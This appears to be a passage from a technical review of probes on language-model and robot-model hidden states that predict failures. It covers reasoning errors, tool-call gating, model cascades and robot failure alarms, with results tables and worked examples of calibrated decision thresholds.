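The researchers counted a wrong trace as missed if, at the final step, the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. Miss rates differ by type of failure.

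| Kind of failure | Missed, 4B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the model | 72% | 80% |
| Lost at one step | 71% | 81% |
| Near miss | 49% | 47% |

The probe could be well calibrated despite the high rates. Only 17% of the 8B model's traces were wrong, so a calibrated probe will often give a doubtful answer a 60% or 70% chance of being correct and still be accurate on average. A stricter threshold would catch more errors but also flag more correct answers.

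The difference between near misses and lost traces is harder to attribute to other factors. After the researchers controlled for trace length, the position of the answer, the problem's difficulty and the chance of success at the start, the 8B probe was still 12.5 percentage points more likely to miss a lost trace than a near miss. For the 4B model the difference was 3.7 points, below the 8 points they had set in advance as the smallest meaningful effect. This may be because, after a decisive mistake, the model works out the wrong solution consistently, with few signs of uncertainty. Orgad and colleagues' probes also had trouble with errors that a model repeats.

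A second probe on the same hidden states reversed the order. For wrong traces, it was trained to predict the share of continuations that succeeded instead of the final result. At 8B, the first probe scored a random lost trace above a random near miss 76% of the time, and the second did so 40% of the time. The hidden states therefore support either order, and a probe's ranking of failures depends on how it was trained. The training target may not be the only cause, because the probes differed in other ways, such as whether they could use later steps when scoring earlier ones. The second probe was also slightly worse at separating right traces from wrong ones.

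The researchers used a different method, transcoders, to distinguish problems beyond the model's ability from those it failed because of a single step. Transcoders represent part of a layer's computation as a long list of sparse features, much as FailSAE's autoencoder does for hidden states. Using one wrong trace per problem, these features separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.72 for the 8B model, compared with 0.67 for the best method without access to the model's internals and 0.65 for the raw hidden states. This could help a user decide whether to try again, but only after learning that the answer is wrong.

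### Finding the fatal step

Lost traces usually go wrong late, typically about three-quarters of the way through for the 8B model. This allows a very simple rule. For a trace with L steps, the length rule predicts that the fatal step is

t = round( f · (L − 1) )

The fraction f is fitted on other traces. If f is 0.75 and the trace has 21 steps, the prediction is step 15.

At 4B, the length rule located the fatal step to within two steps in 46.9% of lost traces. A probe that used the whole trace and was trained to find this step reached 46.3%, and it did not beat the rule in any of ten training runs. At 8B, the only probe tested reached 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule. Averaging five of the 4B probes beat the rule by 2.6 points in one version of the training, so those probes contained some information beyond length.

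Two flaws in the data could be hiding a stronger signal. Because of a processing error, many hidden states came from too early in the trace, including the state meant to represent the final step in about half of the traces. The labels are also uncertain, because each chance of success is estimated from only 4 to 16 continuations. Subhnil and colleagues think the labels are the bigger problem. These probes failed, but probes trained on better data might succeed.

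### Why the final result is a poor teacher

Traces A, B and C all end in a wrong answer, so a probe trained on final results gets the same label, "wrong", for every step of all three, including the sound steps in trace B before its mistake.

A probe can still learn to estimate the chance of success from such labels if it is trained on many traces. If 100 traces reach similar hidden states and 30 of them end in a right answer, the probe should learn to output 0.3 there. Subhnil and colleagues prove that the ideal output for a probe trained on these labels is the average chance of success among traces with the same hidden states. At the end of a trace, that chance is near zero both when the problem is too hard for the model and when the model went wrong at a single step, so even an ideal probe couldn't separate those two groups by its final score.

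But it should score near misses higher than lost traces, because near misses still have some chance of success at the end. The actual probe scored them lower. So the labels don't fully explain this, and the probe must also have failed to recover the true chance of success from the hidden states.

The fatal step is even harder to predict, because it depends on what happens later. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of success after step 10. In most traces that continue from there, it never recovers, which makes step 10 or an earlier step fatal. In a few, it finds a better approach at step 12 and its chance rises to 60%, before it makes another mistake. The correct label for step 10 differs between these cases even though the first ten steps are identical, so a probe that sees only those steps can't be right in both, whatever labels it was trained on. This limit can't explain why the 4B probe that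 used the whole trace did worse than the length rule.

Detecting a likely failure also doesn't guarantee that a user can fix it. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had a model write questions about its own partial solution, and trained a probe on the hidden states before and after each question. The probe's predictions matched actual success rates reasonably well. When it predicted a likely failure, a second copy of the model answered the question and the first revised its work. These revisions were as likely to break a correct solution as to fix a wrong one.

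### Two answers to the same question

The previous section's test on the first 48 tokens of a response comes from Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The model, Ouro-RLTT, passes each token through the same 48 layers four times, so it produces four hidden states per layer. Its task was to decide whether a statement in a logic puzzle was true, false or unknown.

An earlier version of the experiment cut each response just before the line labelled as the final answer. Kirin found that 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting whether the answer would be correct. The new test therefore included only responses that had not stated an answer within the first 48 tokens. The table gives AUROCs on two sets of puzzles.

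| Puzzles and baseline | Baseline | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| Second set, token probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 |
| Second set, token probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |

The hidden states seemed to add 0.24 on the first set and 0.15 on the second when the baseline used only token probabilities. Once the baseline included facts about the puzzle, such as its length and the number of reasoning steps it required, only the gain of about 0.05 remained. Its 95% interval ran from −0.006 to 0.109, so the true gain could be zero. Kirin also had to combine the features differently, because the earlier method had given the few baseline features almost no weight beside thousands of hidden-state numbers.

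Comparing answers to the same question, as Gekhman and colleagues also did, removes the effect of question difficulty. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 easy questions correctly and 50 of 100 hard ones. A score that indicates only whether a question is easy or hard has an AUROC of 0.78 over all 200 answers, counting ties as half. But it gives right and wrong answers to the same question equal scores, so it can't distinguish them better than chance. The same is true of a score based only on the question's subject, its wording or anything else fixed before the model starts to write.

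Kirin's probe ranked 74% of such pairs correctly, compared with 52% for the baseline, so the hidden states were reflecting something about how each attempt was going. There were only 73 pairs, all from the second set. The test covers only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so it can't show whether a probe would recognise a problem the model can't solve, the most common kind of failure in Subhnil and colleagues' data.

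A signal specific to one attempt can still be visible in the text. A simple classifier using the words in the same 48 tokens was right on 75% of the pairs. Timing may explain this, because the wrong response committed to its answer first in 78% of all 237 pairs from the second set. The probe was right on 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others, so it may have been detecting responses that were about to rush to a conclusion. But in the mathematics problems of *ShorterBetter*, wrong attempts were longer, so a probe that relies on pace in one task could be misleading in another.

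The result also hasn't replicated in other settings so far. The probe was right on 53% of 253 pairs from school mathematics problems and 57% of 102 pairs from another version of Ouro, and both intervals include 50%.

The looped design did show how the information builds up during the computation. A separate test used probes to pick the best of several finished answers, which guessing would do 28% of the time. Probes on the hidden states from layer 8 succeeded 40% of the time after the first pass through the layers, 56% after the second and 63% after the third. Such probes also worked on an ordinary transformer without loops.

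An early prediction is useful mainly because it comes before the answer is finished. When Kirin gave the baseline four finished answers per question, including how well they agreed, adding the early probe made no measurable difference in deciding which answers to accept. In another test, a probe dropped four of six attempts after 80 tokens and later chose between the remaining two. This gave 45.6% accuracy, compared with 40.6% for finishing three attempts and choosing among them. The difference could be due to chance, and dropping attempts early used slightly more tokens (868 per question, compared with 814).

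## Systems that act on the prediction: tool calls, larger models and robots

When a probe stops a reasoning trace too early, the worst result is usually a wrong answer. Mistakes can do much more harm when a language model can delete files or a robot can knock things over. A system that acts on a predicted chance of success therefore needs a threshold that reflects the consequences of a wrong prediction.

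### When to act

Suppose a right action gains G, a wrong one loses L, and doing nothing has no effect. If the chance of success is p, acting gains on average

pG − (1 − p)L

This is positive when p is greater than L/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 4, the threshold is 0.8. At 0.8, four of every five actions succeed and gain a total of 4, and the one failure loses 4.

The rule needs a true probability, so a good ranking isn't enough. Suppose a system proposes 200 actions, of which 100 have a 95% chance of success and 100 have a 60% chance. Taking the safer 100 gains 95 and loses 20, for a net of 75. Taking the riskier 100 gains 60 and loses 160, for a net of −100. The table shows the results of applying the 0.8 threshold to four different scores.

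| Score | Safer 100 | Riskier 100 | AUROC | Actions taken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.75 | safer 100 | 75 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.75 | all 200 | −25 |
| Underconfident | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 | none | 0 |
| Same for every action | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.50 | none | 0 |

The calibrated, overconfident and underconfident scores rank the actions identically, but only the calibrated scores lead to the right decisions. Calibration alone isn't enough either. If every action gets a score of 0.775, the scores are perfectly calibrated, because 155 of the 200 would succeed, but they can't identify the safer actions. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) shows that poorly calibrated scores can still lead to the right decisions. Scoring every right answer 0.75 and every wrong one 0.25 produces a large calibration error, but no wrong decisions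 when the threshold is 0.5.

Someone with a badly calibrated score can also try different thresholds on graded examples and keep the best one. For the overconfident score above, any threshold between 0.85 and 0.99 gives the full 75. But they have to repeat this search whenever G or L changes, whereas with a calibrated score they only need to recompute L/(G + L).

### Checking a tool call before it runs

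A tool call is a command that a language model writes for another program, such as a request for a weather forecast. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to remove a file called slash.txt and a model that responds with a command to delete the whole file system. Before a call runs, the paper's method, MICE (model-internal confidence estimation), predicts whether the call is right.

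A language model normally chooses each token by multiplying its last hidden state by an output matrix W and taking the token with the highest score. MICE applies the same matrix to the hidden states of the earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens. For layer i and position t, the chosen token is the one with the highest score in

hₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ W

where hₜ₋₁⁽ⁱ⁾ is that layer's hidden state at the previous token. Each layer thus produces its own draft of the call. In one example, the user wants the date one year after 15 October 2022. Llama 3-8B's drafts from layers 5 and 15 are gibberish, and the draft from layer 25 mostly repeats words from the question. The draft from layer 31 mentions adding to a date, and the last layer, the 32nd, produces a complete call that adds 365 days.

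MICE measures how similar each draft is to the final call using BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts using a separate language model. These similarities and the probability of the call are the features of a logistic regression or a random forest, which averages many decision trees. Subramani and colleagues expected that a call that forms gradually over the later layers would be more reliable than one that changes sharply at the end.

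They trained MICE on 1,500 graded calls to 50 tools and tested it on another 750. They measured expected tool-calling utility, which applies the decision rule with a gain of 1 for a right call, 0 for no call, and a loss of 1/9, 1 or 9 for a wrong call. These losses give thresholds of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows the average gain per request, using the random forest version of MICE. The recalibrated score replaces the call's probability with the success rate of training calls that had similar probabilities.

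| Model and score | Wrong call loses 1/9 | Wrong call loses 1 | Wrong call loses 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B, call probability | 0.351 | 0.015 | −0.323 |
| Llama 3-8B, recalibrated | 0.356 | 0.033 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3-8B, MICE | 0.356 | 0.100 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, call probability | 0.240 | −0.129 | −0.579 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, recalibrated | 0.229 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, MICE | 0.248 | 0.072 | 0.023 |
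| Llama 3.2-3B, call probability | 0.231 | −0.209 | −1.528 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, recalibrated | 0.229 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama 3.2-3B, MICE | 0.237 | 0.071 | 0.013 |

When wrong tool calls were heavily penalized, most of the improvement came from recalibration, which used only the output. Recalibration seems to have avoided losses by making no calls, while MICE identified a few worth making.

MICE includes the call's probability among its features, so comparing MICE with the recalibrated score gives a rough measure of what the intermediate layers add. The gain was 0.055 to 0.071 points per request when a wrong call lost 1 point, and 0.013 to 0.024 when it lost 9. A baseline that used more of the output might have reduced these gains. They are also small compared with what perfect decisions would earn, which is about 0.42 points per request at any level of risk, since Llama 3-8B's calls were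 right about 42% of the time, judging by its results when nearly every call goes ahead.

Subramani and colleagues also report that MICE works on tools missing from its training data, but it loses most of its advantage on them. The random forest's gain for Llama 3-8B, averaged over all thresholds, fell from 0.144 to 0.096, below the recalibrated score's 0.110. It also fell below the recalibrated score for Llama 3.2-3B, but stayed above it for Llama 3.1-8B. The logistic regression version was more consistent, roughly matching recalibration on all three models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MICE, because the recalibrated score had training examples from every tool.

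MICE needs relatively few graded calls because it reduces each layer to a single number, but it has to decode a draft from every layer and run a second model to compare the drafts. The later ACUTE method avoids both steps by training a random forest directly on the hidden states, or on 10 or 20 principal components from each layer. For Gemma 3-12B, ACUTE led to better decisions with 25 graded tool calls than recalibrated probabilities did with 1,000. For a larger model that took almost 16 seconds to write a call, the forest added less than 0.0001 seconds.

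ACUTE's benefit depended on the task. Compared with using recalibrated probabilities, it raised the average score for six models from 0.78 to 0.88 on tool calls, from 0.79 to 0.83 on exam questions and from 0.77 to 0.78 on summaries of scientific papers, on a scale where 1 means perfect decisions.

### When no tool fits

A call can also be wrong because none of the available tools suits the request. In an example from *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a user wants the area of a triangle, but the only tool calculates body-mass index. Gemma 3-4B calls the tool anyway and enters the triangle's height as a person's height.

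T-Lens combines the entropy of the model's token probabilities with two measurements of the model's hidden state just before the answer. Each measurement uses a direction built from contrasting words, such as "irrelevant" and "relevant", without any graded tool calls. One direction reflects uncertainty, and the other reflects whether the tools fit.

With thresholds that blocked 5% of necessary calls, entropy alone stopped 35% of inappropriate calls and T-Lens stopped 52%. T-Lens already includes entropy, so the hidden state accounts for the extra 17 points. Malagnino and colleagues also set the thresholds on separate data, as a real user would have to. With those thresholds, a probe trained on labelled calls stopped 61%, T-Lens 56% and entropy 41%, so training on labels gave only a small gain over T-Lens. On two other benchmarks, T-Lens stopped 55% and 17% of inappropriate calls at the 5%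 setting, so its benefit varies widely.

Capping the share of necessary calls that are blocked avoids having to estimate G and L, but it doesn't ensure that blocking is worthwhile. About a third of the calls T-Lens withheld were necessary.

A probe can also help decide whether a model needs a tool. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), Qwen3-4B reached 90.4% accuracy with a hidden-state probe, making about 0.76 tool calls per task. With about the same number of calls, its accuracy was 87.1% when it judged for itself whether it needed a tool, and 85.6% with a rule based on the probability of its first token.

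### Passing hard questions to a larger model

A hospital can run a small language model on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere, but small models get more questions wrong. *HARISSA* uses probes to decide which questions should get more computation and which should go to a person. On a single device, a model with 4 billion parameters can answer directly or reason first. On a server, *HARISSA* chooses among models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

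HARISSA tries these options from cheapest to most expensive. For each one except the last, a probe on the hidden state at the end of the question estimates the chance of a right answer. If the estimate is too low, HARISSA skips that option. Otherwise the model answers, and a second probe on the hidden state at the end of the answer estimates whether it is right. If that estimate is too low, HARISSA discards the answer and tries the next option.

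Suppose both thresholds are 60%. The 2B model has an estimated 40% chance of success, so HARISSA skips it. The 4B model has an estimated 70% chance, so it answers, but the second probe estimates only a 50% chance that the answer is correct. HARISSA then tries the 9B model, whose estimated chance of success is also high enough. The second probe gives its answer an 80% chance of being correct, so HARISSA stops. If the last model's answer gets a low estimate, the question can go to a person.

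Training for HARISSA changes the language model itself, as Kadavath and colleagues' training did. The researchers first have every option answer every training question and grade the answers. They then train a small set of extra weights so that the hidden states predict these grades better, and fit new linear probes to the changed states.

The table gives AUROCs for the 4B model, averaged over two settings, one where it answers directly and one where it reasons first. MedQA contains medical exam questions, and BBH contains general reasoning problems.

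| Information used | MedQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question, separate model | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Hidden state before answering | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Hidden state after answering | 0.83 | 0.92 |

On BBH, the question's wording is a good guide to its difficulty, so a classifier that sees only the text comes within 0.07 of the first probe. On MedQA, the text classifier is barely better than guessing, probably because success depends on whether the model knows a particular fact. Waiting for the answer helps much more on MedQA than on BBH.

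The paper's main text reports that fine-tuning raised the AUROC of the probe after the answer by 0.12 on MedQA and 0.09 on BBH. Its detailed figures for a single training run average 0.07 and 0.12, so fine-tuning clearly helped, but by an uncertain amount on each task. The AUROC of the probe before the answer rose by at most 0.04. Fine-tuning changed the accuracy of the model's answers by less than two points. Without fine-tuning, HARISSA was about 2.5 points less accurate on both tasks.

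The next table shows the savings. FrugalGPT, an earlier system, also moves from small models to larger ones, using a separate text classifier to score each answer.

| System | MedQA accuracy | MedQA time | BBH accuracy | BBH time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device, direct answers | 78.8% | 9.8 s | 82.2% | 5.7 s |
| Device, always reasoning | 86.2% | 81.0 s | 90.6% | 44.9 s |
| Device, HARISSA | 85.7% | 33.0 s | 88.7% | 11.7 s |
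| Server, 4B model only | 78.8% | 9.8 s | 82.8% | 5.7 s |
| Server, 9B model only | 83.3% | 20.5 s | 87.3% | 9.8 s |
| Server, 27B model only | 88.4% | 29.9 s | 93.3% | 15.2 s |
| Server, FrugalGPT | 69.4% | 11.4 s | 71.4% | 6.8 s |
| Server, HARISSA | 81.8% | 11.6 s | 91.3% | 8.1 s |

On the device, HARISSA came within one percentage point of constant reasoning, averaged over these two tasks and a third, MedMCQA. The reported 2.7-fold saving is the average of the ratios for the three tasks. For equal numbers of questions from each task, the total time falls by a factor of 2.3.

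The probe before the answer contributed nothing to this saving. Tuning set the skip threshold to zero on all three tasks, so the model always answered directly first and reasoned only if the second probe rejected the answer. On MedQA, it reasoned on about 29% of questions. The first probe was useful on the server, where skipping a model saves its whole answering time. Removing this probe lowered accuracy on MedQA by 6.3 points and made answers slightly slower.

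HARISSA beat FrugalGPT by 12 points on MedQA, but FrugalGPT is a weak baseline there because it was slower and much less accurate than using the 4B model for everything. HARISSA was three points more accurate than the 4B model and took 1.8 seconds longer. On MedMCQA, it was three points less accurate than the 4B model and only slightly faster. Its result on BBH is much stronger, since it beat the 9B model by four points and took less time.

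The same decision rule applies to sending questions to a person. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.2 for a referral, the system should deliver an answer only when its chance of being right exceeds 0.8. HARISSA's objective penalizes referrals, but the researchers decided when to refer a question by reusing the threshold for trying the next model, which they had chosen to balance accuracy against time. As a result, the server referred no medical questions, even though 18% of its MedQA answers and 40% of its MedMCQA answers were wrong.

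When the researchers referred the 10% of BBH questions on the device that the probe ranked least certain, wrong answers fell from 11.3% of all questions to 4.9%. Choosing the same number of questions by the probability of the answer's tokens left 7.6% wrong. The researchers didn't test a score that combined the probe with token probability.

### Raising an alarm before a robot fails

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure how often an alarm comes no later than the mistake, because an AUROC that counts late alarms as successes gives little indication of whether anyone could have prevented the failure.

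Their probe, VLA-TuG, uses hidden states from one layer of the robot's model. At each step, it averages the states for each of two cameras and for the instruction, giving 6,144 numbers in all. A small recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, turns these into a failure score. It also predicts the type of failure, such as a missed grasp or the wrong object.

Gemini, Google's AI model, labels each attempt from a video. For failures, it gives the type of failure and the earliest moment when the mistake becomes apparent or a human operator would take over. This costs about one cent per failed attempt.

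VLA-TuG labels every step up to that moment as a failure and leaves out the steps after it. SAFE, an earlier probe, labels all steps of a failed attempt as failures, so it also learns to recognise a robot that has already dropped something. When Podolinsky and colleagues used SAFE's labelling for their own probe, early detection got worse in every test on LIBERO-X, their largest set of simulated tasks. VLA-TuG's labels still mark the sound steps before a mistake as failures, much as the final-result labels did for reasoning traces.

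The table shows how well VLA-TuG and the better version of SAFE detect failures early. Each figure is the percentage of failures detected in time, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. An uninformative score would get about 20. π0.5 and GR00T are robot models, and the LIBERO-X and real-robot tests use GR00T.

| Test | SAFE, seen tasks | VLA-TuG, seen tasks | SAFE, unseen tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks |
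|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.5 | 75.1 | 34.9 | 47.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 74.1 | 70.5 | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 64.6 | 67.9 | 40.4 | 40.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 64.7 | 67.0 | 41.2 | 47.0 |
| LIBERO-X, new skills | 62.5 | 67.8 | 30.1 | 39.0 |
| Real robot | 44.5 | 47.6 | 25.1 | 25.8 |

Both probes lost much of their accuracy on unseen tasks. On LIBERO-X, VLA-TuG's advantage was clearest on new skills, which differed most from the training tasks. On the real robot, neither probe did much better than guessing on unseen tasks, and the difference between them was far smaller than the variation between test splits. SAFE also overtakes VLA-TuG there if the failures are labelled one second later.

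Hidden states were better predictors than the robot's output in the simulated tests. STAC, which compares the movements the model plans at successive steps, scored 21.5 on new skills, about the level of guessing. No method in the study combined the planned movements with VLA-TuG's hidden-state score, so it is unknown how much the combination would add.

### Setting the alarm

To set an alarm threshold, Podolinsky and colleagues choose the highest false-alarm rate and the lowest early-detection rate they will accept. They then apply a statistical method called Learn-then-Test to attempts that the probe wasn't trained on. The method tests 181 thresholds and accepts only those with strong evidence that both requirements hold. The chance that it accepts any unsuitable threshold is at most 10%, provided that later attempts resemble the ones used for the test.

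Trying so many thresholds makes the test strict. With 80 successful attempts and a false-alarm limit of 20%, a threshold passes only if it causes at most 6 false alarms, or 7.5%. If no threshold passes, the method returns no threshold. The real robot had only 12 to 14 successful attempts for this test, and even 14 with no false alarms would be too few to certify a 20% limit. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore tested the guarantee only in simulation.

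They ran the test 14 times on LIBERO-X, with a false-alarm limit of 20% and a requirement to detect at least 35% of failures in time. The method found a threshold in seven runs. On seen tasks, all seven met both requirements, with an average false-alarm rate of 10% and an average detection rate of 58%. On unseen tasks, where the guarantee doesn't apply, five of the seven met the false-alarm limit and four met the detection requirement.

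A more common method, which limits only false alarms, stayed within the 20% limit in eight of 14 runs on seen tasks and three of 14 on unseen ones. The comparison favors Learn-then-Test because its results exclude the seven runs in which it found no threshold. The common method is also guaranteed to meet the limit only on average, so it is expected to exceed it in some runs.

The two requirements also give a minimum for the share of alarms that are real. If a fraction π of attempts fail, the false-alarm rate is at most α and the early detection rate is at least β, that share is at least

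πβ / ( πβ + (1 − π)α )

About 58% of the simulated attempts failed, so with α = 0.20 and β = 0.35, at least 71% of alarms correspond to actual failures. If only 10% of attempts failed, the same requirements would guarantee only 16%. A robot that rarely fails therefore needs a much lower false-alarm rate before stopping at every alarm is worthwhile.

### Predicting the type of failure

Knowing what is about to go wrong could help a robot choose between stopping, trying again and calling for help. On the real robot, VLA-TuG identified the type of failure with 54.3% accuracy on seen tasks but only 21.7% on unseen tasks, compared with 20% for always choosing the most common type. These figures average the accuracy for five groups of failures, so that common types don't dominate.

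The gain on unseen tasks is too small to rely on. When Podolinsky and colleagues had the probe predict at the labelled moment of failure instead of at its first alarm, accuracy on unseen tasks fell to 12.1%, below the baseline. The probe may have learned which failures usually occur in each training task. It had little chance to learn patterns that carry over to new tasks, because there were only eight real tasks and more than half of the failures were missed grasps. Prediction transferred better in simulation, where accuracy on unseen tasks was 20% to 26%, against a baseline of 14%.

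The probe adds only 0.12 milliseconds to each step, so there is time to act on an alarm. In one demonstration, the gripper missed a toy mushroom without intervention. It grasped the mushroom after an alarm paused the robot and a correction moved its wrist camera towards the mushroom. Podolinsky and colleagues didn't measure how often such corrections work.

Collecting failures on real robots is slow and can damage equipment. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) instead trains linear probes on successful attempts to estimate how much of a task is complete, and its monitor raises an alarm when progress differs from what is expected. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.79 on six simulated tasks and 0.78 on six real ones, matching or beating SAFE, but these figures alone don't measure how many alarms came early enough to prevent the failure.
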